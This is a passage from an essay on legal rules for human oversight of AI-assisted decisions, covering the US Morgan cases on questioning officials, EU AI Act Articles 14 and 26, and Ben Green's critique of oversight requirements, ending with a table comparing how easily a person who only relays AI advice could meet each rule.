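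By the time the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the secretary, Henry Wallace, had testified that he had dipped into the enormous record, read the traders' written arguments and discussed the evidence with his staff. The Court said judges shouldn't "probe the mental processes" of an official who had given the required hearing. It assumed he had understood the evidence well enough, but it overturned his order because the traders had had no fair chance to answer the government's case. In 1941 it added that nobody should have questioned Wallace about how he reached his decision, just as nobody may question a judge about theirs.

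Courts have good reasons for this restraint. If everyone who lost a case could question the official under oath, officials would have little time left to decide cases. They might also stop discussing their doubts openly with staff. Judges can instead examine the written reasons and overturn a decision if those reasons are bad.

That worked fairly well when an official who had ignored the evidence was likely to produce bad reasons, or when a member of staff had at least read the file. Suppose a town official must hold a hearing before deciding whether a landowner may build on the flood plain. An AI system reads the file and writes ten careful pages refusing permission, and the official signs them after reading only the first. The official has broken the rule from 1936, but a court that sees only the ten pages will probably assume that the official considered everything, and it is more likely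 to miss the breach when the pages are well written.

The Supreme Court allows exceptions. In 1971 it said that judges could question officials if there was a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if the officials had given no formal reasons. In 2019 it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after internal records showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and looked for a reason later. A log in which an official asks a chatbot for reasons to refuse a permit might help a landowner in the same way. It would not be conclusive, because the official may have already decided for good reasons and wanted help writing them up, as officials have long asked staff to do. The landowner would also have to get the log, and American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold many records of their internal deliberations.

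The *Morgan* cases restrict courts, not elected bodies, so a council member can ask the official why she refused the permit even when a judge reviewing the decision normally couldn't.

### Human overseers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight that apply before anything goes wrong. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and reject the output or stop the system.

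Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

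These articles require much more than a person's presence, but the understanding they describe is mostly of the AI system. A benefits officer could know that a system makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular one. "Competence" could include knowledge of the subject, but neither article requires a test of that knowledge. The water official's chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because she used it to draft advice about a barrier rather than to control the floodgates.

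### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
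2. Experiments show that people are generally bad at this work. They follow wrong advice, and they often override the algorithm when it is right.
3. The condition therefore doesn't provide the protection that governments claim for it.
4. It still reassures the public, and it lets agencies and suppliers blame the overseer when the algorithm fails.

Green proposes requiring agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would review that evidence before the agency could use the system.

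The second step is the easiest to challenge, because overseers differ. In the mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often than beginners did. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and the right intentions. This partly answers Green, since few of the experiments gave people all four, but a tired benefits officer with 60 files to approve by evening doesn't have all four either.

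Johann Laux accepts much of the criticism and proposes that institutions distrust their overseers as well as their algorithms, for instance by making some decisions collectively and limiting how long anyone serves as an overseer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that an overseer may have purposes other than catching errors, such as treating applicants with dignity or taking responsibility. But an overseer who is there to take responsibility and can't catch errors is close to the scapegoat Green describes.

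An employer could meet Green's demand for evidence by planting errors in closed cases and publishing how many the overseers caught. If they caught few, the employer would know that it needed better training or a different system. Articles 14 and 26 do not specifically require employers to do this.

The rules differ most in how easily someone who only relays AI advice could satisfy them:

| Rule | What the person has to do | Could someone who only relays do it? |
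|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in *Weber* | Tell the lawyer about the AI so that the lawyer can tell the court | Yes |
| Checking sources, as in *Kohls* | Make sure that each source exists and supports the claim | Yes, with some care |
| Rule 702 with cross-examination | Defend the method and conclusion under questioning | Only if the questioning is weak |
| Draft Rule 707 | Usually, bring an expert who can explain why the system is reliable | Yes, because the expert does the explaining |
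| The *Morgan* cases | Consider the evidence before deciding | Not honestly, but courts will rarely find out |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Have the competence, training and authority to oversee the system | Possibly, unless the employer tests them |
| A policy that a person must approve each decision | Be there and approve it | Yes |

Cross-examination comes closest to testing understanding directly, but the *Morgan* cases shield most American officials from it when somebody challenges their decisions in court.
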